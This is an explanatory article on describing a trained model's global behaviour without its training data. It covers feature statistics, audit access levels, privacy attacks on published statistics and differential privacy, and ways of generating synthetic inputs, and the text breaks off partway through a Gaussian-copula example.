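# Explaining a whole model from feature statistics, without its training data

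## The problem: describing a model whose data cannot be seen

Data-free global explanation means describing how a trained machine-learning model behaves over its whole range of inputs without access to its training data. It belongs to explainable AI, the part of machine learning that tries to give people usable accounts of why models produce their outputs. For example, a regulator may be allowed to run test cases through a bank's credit model but not to open the bank's customer files. A hospital may buy a diagnostic model trained on another hospital's patient records, which the buyer cannot see. Braun, Mundt and Kersting (2024), in *Deep Classifier Mimicry without Data Access*, observe that access to pre-trained models has become standard in many areas of machine learning, while the original data may be unavailable. The usual reasons are privacy and commercial secrecy.

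A trained model is a function that takes in values and returns an output. Each input variable, such as income or age, is a feature. Developers produce the function by training rather than writing it by hand. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes this process for neural networks. The developers first choose an architecture, which fixes a family of functions that differ only in their weights and biases, the adjustable numbers inside. A learning algorithm, most often some form of gradient descent, then changes those numbers a little at a time so that the predictions deviate less, on average, from the correct answers in the training data. The developers try the result on a separate test set, and if it does badly, they change the settings and train again.

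A trained model runs without its training data, so a bank can share the model and keep its customer records private. The model also returns an output for any input of the right form, including combinations of values that no customer has ever had.

### A loan model with three strategies

Take a bank that scores loan applications on five features. One is home ownership, and 40% of applicants own their home. Income and debt come in standardised form, written z1 and z2: the bank subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so z1 = 1 means an income one standard deviation above the mean. The remaining two features are yes/no flags, "paper application" and "address not verified", and each is on in 5% of records. The model computes its score as follows:

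- if both flags are on, the score is −3;
- otherwise, if the applicant owns a home, the score is −z2;
- otherwise, the score is z1.

A positive score means approval. The model therefore approves homeowners for having below-average debt and everyone else for having above-average income, but it never approves anyone with both flags. Each of these is a decision strategy, a pattern in how the model relies on features across a group of inputs.

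How often each strategy applies depends on the applicants. In this bank's real data, the two flags always occur together, so the flag rule decides 5% of cases. Two in five of the remaining applicants own their home, so the model uses debt in 38% of all cases and income in 57%.

An outsider does not know this, even with the figures above for each feature. Those figures describe marginal distributions, which show how one feature's values are distributed when all the others are ignored. The shares depend on the joint distribution, which describes how the values of all features occur together, including their correlations. Two flags that are each on in 5% of records could coincide in all of those records or in none, and the two 5% figures would be the same. This matters most if the flag rule is a mistake, such as a leftover from an old fraud check that now turns away creditworthy people who applied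 on paper. It would then be a rare failure mode, a kind of wrong or harmful behaviour that appears on a very small share of inputs, and the outsider could not tell from the statistics whether it affects one applicant in twenty or none.

### One decision, or all of them

Suppose three applicants have the same finances, z1 = 1.2 and z2 = 0.5. The first owns a home and scores −0.5, so the bank refuses. The second rents and scores 1.2, so the bank approves. The third also rents, but both flags are on, and the score is −3. A local explanation describes why the model gave its output for one such input. For the first applicant, it would be that she owns a home and has above-average debt.

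*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) formally defines the task of explaining the decision *b(x)* that a model *b* makes on an input *x*. Its method uses *b* and *x* to derive a simpler predictor that people can read. This predictor has to follow *b* only in the neighbourhood of *x*, so it does not describe the model for all possible inputs. Another kind of local explanation is an attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known attribution method. For any one loan applicant, SHAP would return five numbers, one per feature.

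A global explanation describes how a model behaves over its whole range of inputs. Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards algorithm auditing*, associate global explanations mainly with the researchers and designers of algorithms, and local ones with the people a decision affects and with courts and regulators building a discrimination case. That division seems a little too neat, because a regulator judging whether a lending model is fit for use at all also needs a global explanation.

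Many global explanations take the form of a surrogate, a simple model such as a small decision tree that imitates a complex one and that people study in its place. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) treats local and global surrogates as points on one scale, called coverage. As coverage shrinks, a surrogate can become simpler without becoming less accurate, or more accurate without becoming more complex. In the loan model, for example, the short rule "approve if income is above average" is always right for renters without flags, but no single rule that short is right for all applicants.

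### Why global methods want a dataset

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that the surrogate approach requires only the input and output data of the model under study. The outputs are easy to get, since running the model produces them. The inputs are harder, because somebody has to choose them.

The standard definition takes the choice for granted. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), a global explanation method is a function *f(b, D) = c*: it takes in a model *b* and a dataset *D* and returns a comprehensible predictor *c* that mimics *b*. The dataset is one of the two arguments. Methods that start from attributions lean on it just as heavily. A common recipe for the overall importance of a feature is to compute its attribution for every record in a dataset, drop the signs and take the average:

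importance of feature *j* = (1/*n*) × Σ |attribution of *j* for record *i*|, summed over the *n* records.

The same model gives a different average on different records. In the loan case, debt decides 38% of applications. If the bank used the same model in a region where 80% of applicants own their home, and the flags behaved as before, debt would decide 76%. We can therefore say how much the model relies on debt only for a specified group of applicants.

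*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines the thing to be explained as a network together with a distribution of inputs. The paper is mostly about the inner workings of neural networks, but its warning about identifiability also applies to loan models. Several incompatible explanations may fit the chosen questions equally well, and better estimates of uncertainty alone do not solve that problem. For example, if an outsider never submits an application with both flags on, a model with the flag rule and a model without it will both fit every answer received.

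The same dependence affects fidelity, the usual measure of success. Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which a surrogate or summary agrees with the model. The rule "approve if income is above average", applied to everyone, agrees with the loan model on all the unflagged renters, who are 57% of applicants. If income and debt are unrelated and half of applicants are above the mean on each, regardless of home ownership or flags, the rule also agrees by chance on half of the rest. Its fidelity is then 57 + 21.5 = 78.5%. In the region with 80% homeowners, the same rule has a fidelity of 59.5%.

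In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict credit-card defaults from 23 features of clients in Taiwan, then built a decision tree to imitate it, using only invented inputs. At its first split, the tree predicted "no default" for any client with a past payment above 373,000, whatever the client's credit history. Only 6 of the 30,000 real records met that condition. The tree agreed with the network on 82.7% of the invented inputs but only 25.3% of the real ones. Someone without the real data would have seen only the first figure.

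They conclude that an explanation ought to match the model where real cases are dense, and that its accuracy on inputs that never occur matters much less. This is surely right for an everyday summary. It suits someone looking for rare failures less well, because it gives little weight to a region with few real cases, however badly the model behaves there.

### What an outsider may have

Some outsiders can see much more of a model than others. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (Akula and Garibay, 2021) sets out seven phases of an audit, ordered by access, and Koshiyama and colleagues describe much the same phases in more detail. In the first, the auditor cannot run the model and works from checklists. In the second, the auditor has query access, which means submitting inputs and seeing outputs without seeing the model's weights. The developer may share the names, types and ranges of the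 features but not how the data are distributed, so the auditor has to make up the inputs. The third phase adds the real inputs from training, and the fourth adds the real outcomes. The auditor gains control of the model's parameters in the fifth and learns its training objective in the sixth. In the seventh, called "white-box" access, the auditor can see everything.

The gap between the second phase and the third is wide, and neither version of the ladder includes a step there. Feature statistics belong in that gap. They summarize the data one feature at a time, using the range, mean, standard deviation, quantiles (the values below which a given share of records falls) and category frequencies. The table compares the possible positions for the loan model.

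| What the outsider has | Nearest phase in Akula and Garibay | What it gives in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Phase 2 at its barest | Can submit five values and read a score, but must guess what the values stand for |
| Queries with names, types and ranges | Phase 2 | Knows that the flags are yes/no and where income and debt stop, but not how many applicants own a home |
| Queries with feature statistics | None; between 2 and 3 | Knows that 40% own and that each flag is on in 5% of records, but not that the flags coincide |
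| Weights | Phases 5 to 7, which include the data as well | Can find the flag rule in the formula, but not how often it applies |
| Raw data, with queries | Phase 3, or phase 4 with outcomes | Can count the cases and arrive at 5%, 38% and 57% |

The row for weights doesn't fit the ladder well. Akula and Garibay give parameters only to auditors who already have the data, but a company might well release a model's weights and keep its records private. With a real neural network, finding the rule among the weights would also take far more work than reading three lines. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) separates access to a system's inner workings, which ranges from black-box through grey-box to white-box, from "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, source code, training data and other facts about how the system was developed.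 This scheme fits better because an outsider can have plenty of one kind of access and none of the other. Under it, feature statistics would be a small amount of outside-the-box access added to black-box queries.

Casper and colleagues doubt that queries alone are enough to evaluate a model. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so evaluators use rules of thumb to choose the relevant ones, and any bias in that choice carries over into the results. The paper concludes that white-box and outside-the-box access both allow substantially more scrutiny. Feature statistics partly solve the problem of choosing inputs. An outsider who has them no longer needs to guess which values of each feature are plausible, but must still guess which combinations are.

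Laws also differ in the level of access they require. Koshiyama and colleagues read the European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, as requiring only the lowest level, a review of the platform's processes. They read New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, as requiring the fourth level, access to outcomes, because an auditor has to compare results between groups.

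### From statistics to a summary

An outsider who can query the model and has feature statistics from the bank could use those statistics to generate a few thousand synthetic inputs, run them through the model in place of real records, and collect the scores. A local explanation method then explains each score separately, and a clustering algorithm groups the inputs whose explanations are similar. Each cluster is a candidate decision strategy. The outsider describes each cluster in a sentence, reports its share of the inputs, and checks on fresh inputs how often the finished summary predicts what the model does. For the loan model, a perfect result would be three sentences, one each for flags, debt and income, with their respective shares of 5%, 38% and 57%.

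Each step has its own literature, but no established method seems to join them all. The clustering step has perhaps the clearest precedent. *What made you do this?* (2018) explains single decisions by finding minimal sets of input values that are enough on their own to justify the output, and reports that clustering these sets over many data points reveals a model's general decision-making process. This method needs data points worth explaining. Koshiyama and colleagues make a similar assumption when they place surrogate explanations, and synthetic data that resemble the real inputs, at the third level of access, where the auditor already has the real inputs. The procedure above is meant to do this work with second-level access and a page of summary figures.

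## Why data are withheld, and what statistics still reveal

An outsider can start from feature statistics only if the bank is willing to share them while withholding its customer records. Many organisations share statistics but not records for legal and commercial reasons, and there is a good case for this policy.

### The case for sharing only statistics

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Under its principle of data minimisation, an organisation should use no more personal data than its purpose requires. If an auditor can check how a loan model treats homeowners using only the share of homeowners and the spread of incomes, it is hard to justify sending every customer record. Health data are subject to stricter rules. The regulation does not cover anonymous information, so a hospital that shares only averages may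 hope to fall outside it.

*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) gives the example of a lung-cancer model, which has to learn from chest X-rays that are personal data about patients. It also gives a commercial reason for secrecy, which is that organisations spend time and money collecting data, cleaning them and training models, and the result has a market value. A rival lender with the bank's customer file could train a competing model on it, but could do much less with only the customers' average income.

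Sometimes no single organisation has all the data. *Breaking Privacy in Federated Clustering* (Yang, Luo and Li, 2025) describes arrangements in which several parties keep their own records and send only sums or averages to a central server. Some statistics lose little accuracy this way. If one hospital has 600 patients with an average age of 50 and another has 400 with an average age of 60, the server can calculate the joint average of exactly 54 without either hospital seeing the other's records.

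A defender would add that the realistic alternative is often no explanation. Lawyers who would never release the records may well approve a page of averages, because they can read every number on it. Anyone who stole the page would get no names or medical histories. In an average over 1,000 people, each person counts for only a thousandth of the result, which seems too little to detect, and geneticists used to rely on much the same argument.

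### Finding one person in an average

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular person's record was in a dataset. The attacker must already know a good deal about the person, but can still learn something sensitive. If the dataset contains only patients with a certain disease, finding that someone's record was in it reveals that they had the disease.

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed how to do this with averages. They used positions in the genome where people commonly differ. Each position has two versions, A and B, and since everyone carries two copies, a person's own frequency of A is 0, 0.5 or 1. Call that frequency *Y*. Let *M* be the frequency of A in the group under study and *Pop* its frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry. For each position *j*, the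 test computes

*D*ⱼ = |*Y*ⱼ − *Pop*ⱼ| − |*Y*ⱼ − *M*ⱼ|.

This number is positive when the group is closer to the person than the reference population is. If the person is not in the group, the values should average about zero. The test divides the average of *D* over all *s* positions by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of *D* divided by √*s*. A large positive result means the person is probably in the group.

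A rough calculation shows why this works. Suppose the frequency of A at one position is 0.4 in the population, and a person with two copies of A is one of 1,000 people in a study. Her presence raises the expected frequency there to 0.4006. Chance differences between groups of that size are about 0.011, eighteen times as large, so this position alone cannot show whether she took part. But her presence always shifts the frequency towards her own DNA, while chance shifts it in either direction, so combining many positions makes her effect easier to detect. If all positions were like this one and independent of each other, her effect would reach two standard errors with about 1,300 positions and almost 39 with half a million. Neighbouring positions are in fact correlated, which weakens the evidence, but half a million positions still provide far more than is needed.

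Homer and colleagues tested the method on physical mixtures of DNA from two to more than 200 people, using commercial chips that read hundreds of thousands of positions. They could identify people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture. They concluded that publishing only the frequencies from a genetic study does not hide who took part in it.

The attacker needs the person's own genotype and a well-matched reference population. If the ancestry does not match, *D* can drift away from zero for reasons unrelated to membership. The attack also needs very many features. With only five features of comparable strength, as in the loan model, the same calculation gives an effect of 0.12 standard errors, which is too small to detect. An ordinary applicant is therefore quite safe from this attack, even if the bank publishes the average of every feature.

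Statistics protect an unusual applicant less well, because the minimum and maximum of a range are each some real person's value. If the bank reports a maximum income of 4.1 million, one of its customers earns exactly that, and people in the same town may know who it is. Likewise, a category with a frequency of one in 1,000 may describe a single person.

### Sums that change from round to round

Averages also reveal more when an organisation publishes them repeatedly. Suppose a clinic with 1,000 patients reports an average age of 45.02. One patient leaves, and the clinic reports an average of 45.00 for the remaining 999. The patients' ages added up to 45,020 before and 44,955 after, so the patient who left was 65.

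Yang and colleagues studied a much harder version of this subtraction, in which nobody announces who has moved. Their setting is k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that sorts records into *k* groups by repeating two steps. It assigns every record to the nearest group centre, then moves each centre to the average of the records assigned to it. When several organisations run k-means together, some protocols disclose the group sums or centres after every round. The released sums satisfy

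*C* = *WX*,

where *X* contains the records and *W* is a table of zeros and ones showing which record was in which group in each round. The attacker sees *C* but neither *W* nor *X*. Earlier researchers had found that the standard cryptographic attacks on this kind of equation fail here, and many people took that as a sign that releasing the centres was safe.

Yang and colleagues noticed that *W* is far from random. Many records stay in one group throughout, and others switch groups together. Their attack uses the rises and falls in the sums to work out which groups gained or lost records, builds a plausible *W* from these movements, and merges records with identical histories. It then solves as much of the system as it can. The system usually has infinitely many solutions, but some unknowns may still have only one possible value.

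In a small example of theirs, with ages filled in, the ages of persons 1, 2 and 3 add up to 120, those of persons 1, 2 and 4 to 132, and those of persons 3 and 4 to 112. Adding the first and third sums and subtracting the second gives 120 + 112 − 132 = 100, which is twice the age of person 3. So person 3 is 50 and person 4 is 62. For persons 1 and 2, the attacker learns only that their ages add up to 70.

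A run counted as a success if the attack recovered at least one input exactly, even if it did not recover the whole dataset. On invented sets of 20 points in four groups, the attack succeeded in 43% to 48% of 1,000 runs. On the Iris dataset, measurements of 150 flowers, it succeeded in 44.6% of runs with all rounds available and 51.0% with only the last six. On 400 photographs of faces, it succeeded in 77%. The success rate depended heavily on the number of rounds. On one-dimensional invented data, it was zero with two rounds, 86% with three and under 2% with ten.

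These datasets are tiny, and the sums were exact. In a bank with 100,000 customers, many more would share the same history, so an attacker would tend to recover a total for the group rather than one person's record. The result is still a good reason to release feature statistics only once, for one fixed set of people. A bank that updates its page every month, or publishes separate pages for overlapping groups of customers, gives an attacker more equations about the same unknowns.

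### Explanations and answers leak too

The outsider can also query the model, and its answers can reveal whose records were in the training data. Models that have overfitted, or learned the quirks of their training records as well as the general pattern, often respond differently to those records than to new ones. An attacker can train imitation models on similar data, compare their outputs on records they were and were not trained on, and look for the same difference in the real model. Some attacks need only the model's final decision. They test many slightly altered copies of a record and measure how often the decision stays the same.

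Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti (2025), in *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers*, tested whether explaining a model makes this worse. They trained a neural network on Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They then built a decision tree to imitate the network and attacked both, using randomly generated records to prepare the attack. The attack found 32% of the members from the network and 76% from the tree. The share of people identified as members who really were members also rose, from 70% to 78%, so the attack did not find more members only by labelling more people as members.

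The tree-building method TREPAN starts from the real training data and adds to it, so its tree is built partly from the records themselves. A surrogate that an outsider builds from invented inputs draws only on the feature statistics and the model's outputs, so it cannot reveal more about the training records than those two sources already do. Publishing the surrogate may still pass some of that information to people who never had query access.

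The evidence on explanations in general comes mostly from settings where the explainer has the data. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara reviewed 57 studies published between 2019 and 2024, which covered membership inference, model inversion (reconstructing records or sensitive attributes) and model extraction (copying the model). Allana and colleagues report that influence functions are especially risky because they explain a decision by returning the training records that affected it most. Attribution methods that change the input, such as SHAP, have been harder to use for membership inference. They rely partly on unrealistic inputs, which makes the training data less visible but can also make the explanations less faithful to the model. SHAP values can still expose sensitive attributes of the people whose records are explained.

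Counterfactuals, another common kind of local explanation, describe a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. In the loan model, a renter with slightly below-average income could be told that she would have been approved with a slightly above-average income. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what an attacker could learn from a collection of counterfactuals without access to the model. The attacker also had 500 reference records from the same population and applied six attacks that researchers had designed for synthetic data. One attack measures how common records like the target's are in the released collection and divides that by how common they are in the reference set, which resembles the comparison in the genetic test.

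Babaei and colleagues measured the attack's success by AUC, the probability that it gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Compas, a dataset of 6,172 people used to predict reoffending, the combined attack's AUC was between 0.60 and 0.69, depending on how the counterfactuals were made. On the other three datasets, all larger, it was between 0.49 and 0.53. These results are much weaker evidence of a general danger than the paper's conclusion suggests.

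Some people can be exposed even when the attack's AUC is near 0.5. One of the methods returns real training records as counterfactuals, yet the attack against it scored only 0.51 on Adult. AUC is an average over all members, and most of them may never appear in the released collection, but those whose records do appear are completely exposed. At a threshold that misclassified only 1% of non-members as members, the attack found 3.1% of members, about three times what guessing would achieve.

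Model owners can reduce this leakage. In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) tested synthetic training data, privacy-protecting training methods and noise in the explanations as defences against attackers trying to infer a sensitive attribute. At best, they cut the risk by 49.47% while preserving the usefulness of the model and the quality of the explanations.

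The case for sharing statistics also understates the risk to trade secrets. In *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023), explanations helped an attacker copy a model with fewer queries, assuming the attacker knew the type and limits of each feature. Feature statistics would reveal those types and limits.

### Differential privacy and its cost for small groups

The attacks above all exploit the fact that one person's record changes the published result. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much it can do so, usually by adding random noise. Let *M* be a randomised procedure for producing a result, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one person's record. The procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *R*,

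Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *R*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *R*].

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. With ε = 1, changing one person's record can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, which matters because Homer and colleagues' attack depended on outside knowledge. A common variant adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side.

The standard method for a single number is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away on both sides. Its scale is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person's record could change the true answer. Suppose an organisation wants to publish the average age of 1,000 people, all aged between 18 and 98, and the number of people is public. Replacing an 18-year-old with a 98-year-old changes the total by 80 years and the average by 0.08. With ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 0.08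 years, or about a month, and the published average will be within a quarter of a year of the true one in 95% of cases.

Now suppose the organisation wants the average age of a subgroup of 10. Each person contributes a tenth of that average and can change it by 8 years, so the noise that protects them needs a scale of 8 years. The published figure could easily be off by 10 years, and covering 95% of cases means allowing for errors of up to 24 years, which makes the figure almost worthless.

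Publishing several statistics about the same people makes the problem worse, because their values of ε add up. If the organisation publishes 20 such averages with a total ε of 1, each gets an ε of 0.05. The noise in the average age then has a scale of 1.6 years for the whole group and 160 years for the subgroup of 10. Statistics about groups that do not overlap can each use the full ε, as long as each person's record affects only one group, but a smaller group's average still needs more noise.

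Privacy noise distorts counts less than averages. In the loan example, suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants, so that both flags are on for 50 of them. One person can change that count by at most 1, and with ε = 1 the published count would usually fall between 47 and 53. If the bank chose to publish this count, it could therefore reveal that the flags coincide while giving up little privacy. The noise would hide a pattern that affected only two applicants.

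*PriTabICL* (Shah, Bramblett and colleagues, 2026) measured how much splitting real data into groups distorts the synthetic data made from them. Its system produces synthetic records that a language model can use as examples when making predictions. It first clusters the private records with added noise, then generates synthetic records separately for each cluster. Adding noise with standard deviation σ to the counts for a cluster of *n*ₖ people gives a relative noise of σ/*n*ₖ. With *K* clusters of equal size, this is *K* times the relative noise for the whole dataset. The table gives the average gap between the real and synthetic feature distributions for three clusters and ε = 2, where zero is a perfect match.

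| Dataset | Records | Gap with clusters | Gap without clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 19,313 | 0.087 | 0.073 |
| Airline | 77,675 | 0.044 | 0.014 |
| Diabetes | 152,208 | 0.239 | 0.225 |
| Phishing | 7,075 | 0.013 | 0.003 |

The gap grew on all four datasets, by a factor of about four on Phishing, the smallest dataset. Clustering still improved predictions on Phishing by 5.3 points of F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. It didn't significantly improve predictions on the other three. Less accurate statistics about the right groups can evidently be more useful than accurate ones about everybody, but not reliably.

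The noise also affected the clusters themselves. On Adult with ε = 1, Shah and colleagues asked for three clusters, but on average only 1.6 contained any records, and the largest held 84% of people. An outsider who received statistics for those clusters would have learned very little about smaller groups, because the private clustering had hardly separated them from the rest.

### Releasing synthetic records instead

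A data owner could also train a generator on the real records and release synthetic records that resemble them. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, tested how much privacy this gives. In each trial, they generated 1,000 synthetic records from 1,000 real ones. An attacker with 10,000 other records from the same population then tried to decide whether a target person was in the real data. The attacker's advantage is the rate at which members are correctly identified as members minus the rate at which non-members are wrongly identified as members. An attacker who sees the real records has an advantage of 1, so the researchers defined the privacy gain as 1 minus the advantage of an attacker who sees only the synthetic ones.

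People chosen at random had a gain close to 1, which is almost perfect protection, but people with rare categories or extreme values had lower gains. In a dataset of hospital records from Texas, four of the five outliers had an average gain below 0.8 with all three ordinary generators under one of the attacks. With CTGAN, a generator based on neural networks, one of the five had a gain below 0.005, so releasing synthetic records protected that patient hardly more than releasing the real ones.

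IndHist, the simplest generator in the test, is the most relevant here because it uses only marginal distributions. It counts how often each value of each feature occurs, then draws every feature independently. Even so, on Adult the gain for one outlier fell below 0.32 when the attacker looked at correlations in the synthetic data. Stadler and colleagues suggest that strong correlations in the real data may remain after independent sampling, but this seems doubtful because such sampling should remove them except by chance. The attack may instead have relied on individual features, such as a rare category that was present or absent.

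IndHist produces its records from the frequency tables alone, so anyone with the tables could generate similar records and run the same attack. Full frequency tables are therefore at least as revealing as the synthetic data. A mean and a few quantiles contain less information and should be safer, as long as the bank doesn't include the exact minimum and maximum.

Generators with differential privacy did not solve the problem at first. With ε = 0.1, theory limits the attacker's advantage to e^0.1 − 1, or about 0.105, so the privacy gain should be at least 0.89, but two of the five Texas outliers had a gain below 0.1. Stadler and colleagues traced the failure to the software, which read the range of each number and the list of possible categories directly from the private data, without adding noise. An attacker could detect a person with a record-high hospital bill from the range alone. When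 the researchers supplied the ranges and categories separately, most of the outliers had the privacy gain that theory guarantees. They took the Texas ranges from another year's records, which an organisation with a small, unique dataset may not have.

Feature statistics have one clear advantage over synthetic records: the owner knows which figures are in a short list of means and quantiles, and can remove the dangerous ones. Stadler and colleagues found that nobody could predict which properties of the real data a synthetic data generator would preserve, or therefore who would be at risk.

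They also tried a traditional clean-up procedure based on guidance from NHS England, the body that runs the English health service. It removes records with rare categories, cuts off numerical values at the 95% quantile and makes other details coarser. Outliers who were likely to be removed had a gain of at least 0.8, while the other three had a gain of 0.3 or less under at least one attack. A bank could treat its feature statistics similarly by reporting the 5% and 95% quantiles instead of the minimum and maximum and merging rare categories. This would protect the customers who stand out most, but the outsider would not see the unusual values, where the model has had the fewest examples to learn from.

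## Building synthetic inputs from feature statistics

The loan model can score only complete applications, so an outsider with only a page of feature statistics has to invent a value for every feature of every applicant. The more statistics the bank includes, the more closely the invented applicants can resemble real ones.

### Uniform draws over ranges

Suppose the bank discloses only the range of each numerical feature and the list of categories for each categorical one. The outsider can then draw each number uniformly from its range and pick each feature's category with equal probability.

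*Generating counterfactual explanations without access to training data*, a tutorial for the open-source counterfactual library DiCE, describes the data using only feature ranges and lists of categories. For the Adult data, the user enters an age range of 17 to 90, a range of 1 to 99 working hours a week, and categories that include eight levels of education and five kinds of marital status. When the user supplies no table of records, DiCE switches to a separate interface for private data. The random sampler in DiCE's source code then draws each feature's value uniformly and independently of the others.

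Unusually high proportions of the people generated this way have a doctorate (one in eight), are widowed (one in five) or are over 65 (about a third). To limit this, the sampler starts from copies of the person whose decision it is explaining. It changes one feature, then a second, and changes more only if it still has too few counterfactuals.

The tutorial's other search methods also give strange results when they have only feature ranges. In its example, the model predicts a low income for a single 22-year-old woman who finished high school and works 45 hours a week in a service job. One of the counterfactuals is a 90-year-old woman with a doctorate who works 99 hours a week, still in a service job. The model does predict a high income for such a person, so the counterfactual describes the model correctly, but it is no use to the woman or to an auditor who wants to know how the model treats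 people who exist.

One of DiCE's search methods needs the entire training data, and DiCE raises an error if a user tries to combine it with the private interface. When calculating distances, DiCE normally divides the difference in a numerical feature by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the median. If it has only the features' ranges, it weights all features equally unless the user enters the deviations by hand.

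In the loan model, uniform draws turn each flag on in half of the inputs and both flags on in a quarter. The outsider will almost certainly notice the flag rule, but it will appear five times as common as it is. For numerical features, uniform draws can put too few inputs in the range where most customers are. If the highest income is 4.1 million and most customers earn under 100,000, only about 2% of the draws fall in that range.

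### Independent draws from each feature

With full feature statistics, the outsider can match each marginal distribution. The outsider draws categories at their real frequencies, so 40% of the invented applicants own their home. For a numerical feature, the outsider draws a number *u* between 0 and 1 and looks up the value below which that share of records falls. If a quarter of applicants earn less than 30,000 and half earn less than 40,000, then *u* = 0.40 is three-fifths of the way from 0.25 to 0.50, and linear interpolation gives an income of 36,000. If the bank hides its extremes by reporting only the quantiles from 5% to 95%, the outsider has to guess the values for a tenth of the draws.

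LIME, a widely used library for local explanations, can work from feature statistics. It explains one decision by running the model on invented inputs, 5,000 by default, and fitting a simple linear formula to the scores, with more weight on inputs close to the case being explained. The "training_data_stats" option in its tabular explainer takes means, standard deviations, minimums, maximums, feature values and their frequencies. The option has an effect only if LIME sorts numerical features into bins, as it does by default. To invent an input, LIME picks a bin or category for each feature according to its frequency, then converts the bins back into numbers.

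MindSpore, a machine-learning framework that includes a version of LIME, has a function that computes these statistics from a table of records. A bank could run it, replace the exact minimums and maximums, and send the outsider only the result. The option to supply statistics seems to be an afterthought in LIME, because in a published copy of its code the training table is still a compulsory argument even when the user supplies them. An outsider would therefore have to pass in a dummy table with the right number of columns.

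According to LIME's tutorial, the library needs a training set to compute statistics on each column. It doesn't use the correlations between columns, even when it has the data to calculate them. A bank analyst with every record would therefore get much the same draws as one with only the column statistics.

Drawing each feature independently gives the wrong frequencies for the loan model's two flags. Each flag is on in 5% of inputs, so both are on in only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the synthetic inputs, compared with 5% of the real ones. Exactly one flag is on in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the synthetic inputs, though this never happens in the bank's data. The flag rule therefore seems to cover 0.25% of applicants. The remaining 99.75% split 40 to 60 between homeowners and renters, which gives 39.9% for debt and 59.85% for income.

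The figures for debt and income are off by less than three percentage points, so the summary would serve most applicants well. But the flag rule nearly disappears. An outsider who scores 1,000 of these inputs can expect two or three with both flags on and has an 8% chance of getting none. If a third flag always came on with the other two, independent draws would turn on all three in only one input in 8,000.

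For every input with both flags on, there are 38 with exactly one. The loan model treats a single flag as no flag, so these impossible inputs do little harm here. A neural network trained on the bank's records would have had no training examples with a single flag, so its training would not have determined how it responds to one. The outsider could end up describing behaviour that no customer will encounter. In *Meaningful Insights*, a thesis on explaining credit-scoring models, Visani (2023) raises a similar concern about models trained on synthetic data, whose explanations carry over to real people only if the synthetic data are reliable.

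### Why assume independence at all

The usual defence of independent draws is the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is. If the possible cases have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

in bits. The principle is to choose, from all the distributions that fit the known facts, the one with the highest entropy.

Let *q* be the share of applicants with both flags on. Since each flag is on for 5%, a share of 0.05 − *q* have only the first flag, the same share have only the second, and 0.90 + *q* have neither. Any *q* from 0 to 0.05 fits the bank's page. Entropy peaks where its derivative with respect to *q* is zero, which happens when

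*q*(0.90 + *q*) = (0.05 − *q*)².

The *q*² terms cancel, leaving *q* = 0.0025, which is 0.05 × 0.05, the value under independence. The same holds for any number of features, because the entropy of a joint distribution is at most the sum of the entropies of its marginals and equals that sum only when the features are independent.

The principle is reasonable because any other *q* would assume a positive or negative connection between the flags, for which the outsider has no evidence. Assuming independence also gives some probability to every combination of values that occur separately. An outsider who assumed that the flags never coincide would set *q* = 0 and never test the flag rule.

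But the argument is about what to assume in ignorance, and it uses no evidence about how applicants' features occur together. The entropy is 0.569 bits if the flags never coincide, 0.573 if they are independent and 0.286 if they always coincide. They always coincide in the bank's real data, which therefore have the lowest entropy that the two frequencies allow. Other data could be similar, because features in real records often have common causes. For example, the people who apply on paper may be the same people whose address an online check cannot confirm.

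An outsider can at least work out how far off the assumption might make the estimates. Under any joint distribution, the flag rule covers 0% to 5% of applicants, the debt rule 35% to 40%, and the income rule 55% to 60%. Reporting these ranges next to the estimates would be more honest than reporting 0.25% alone.

### Adding correlations with a Gaussian copula

If the bank also shares the correlation between each pair of features, the outsider can use a Gaussian copula. This method draws related numbers from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and then converts each of them to the scale of its own feature. For income and debt with a correlation of 0.6, one draw might go as follows:

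1. Draw two independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, say 1.0 and −0.5.
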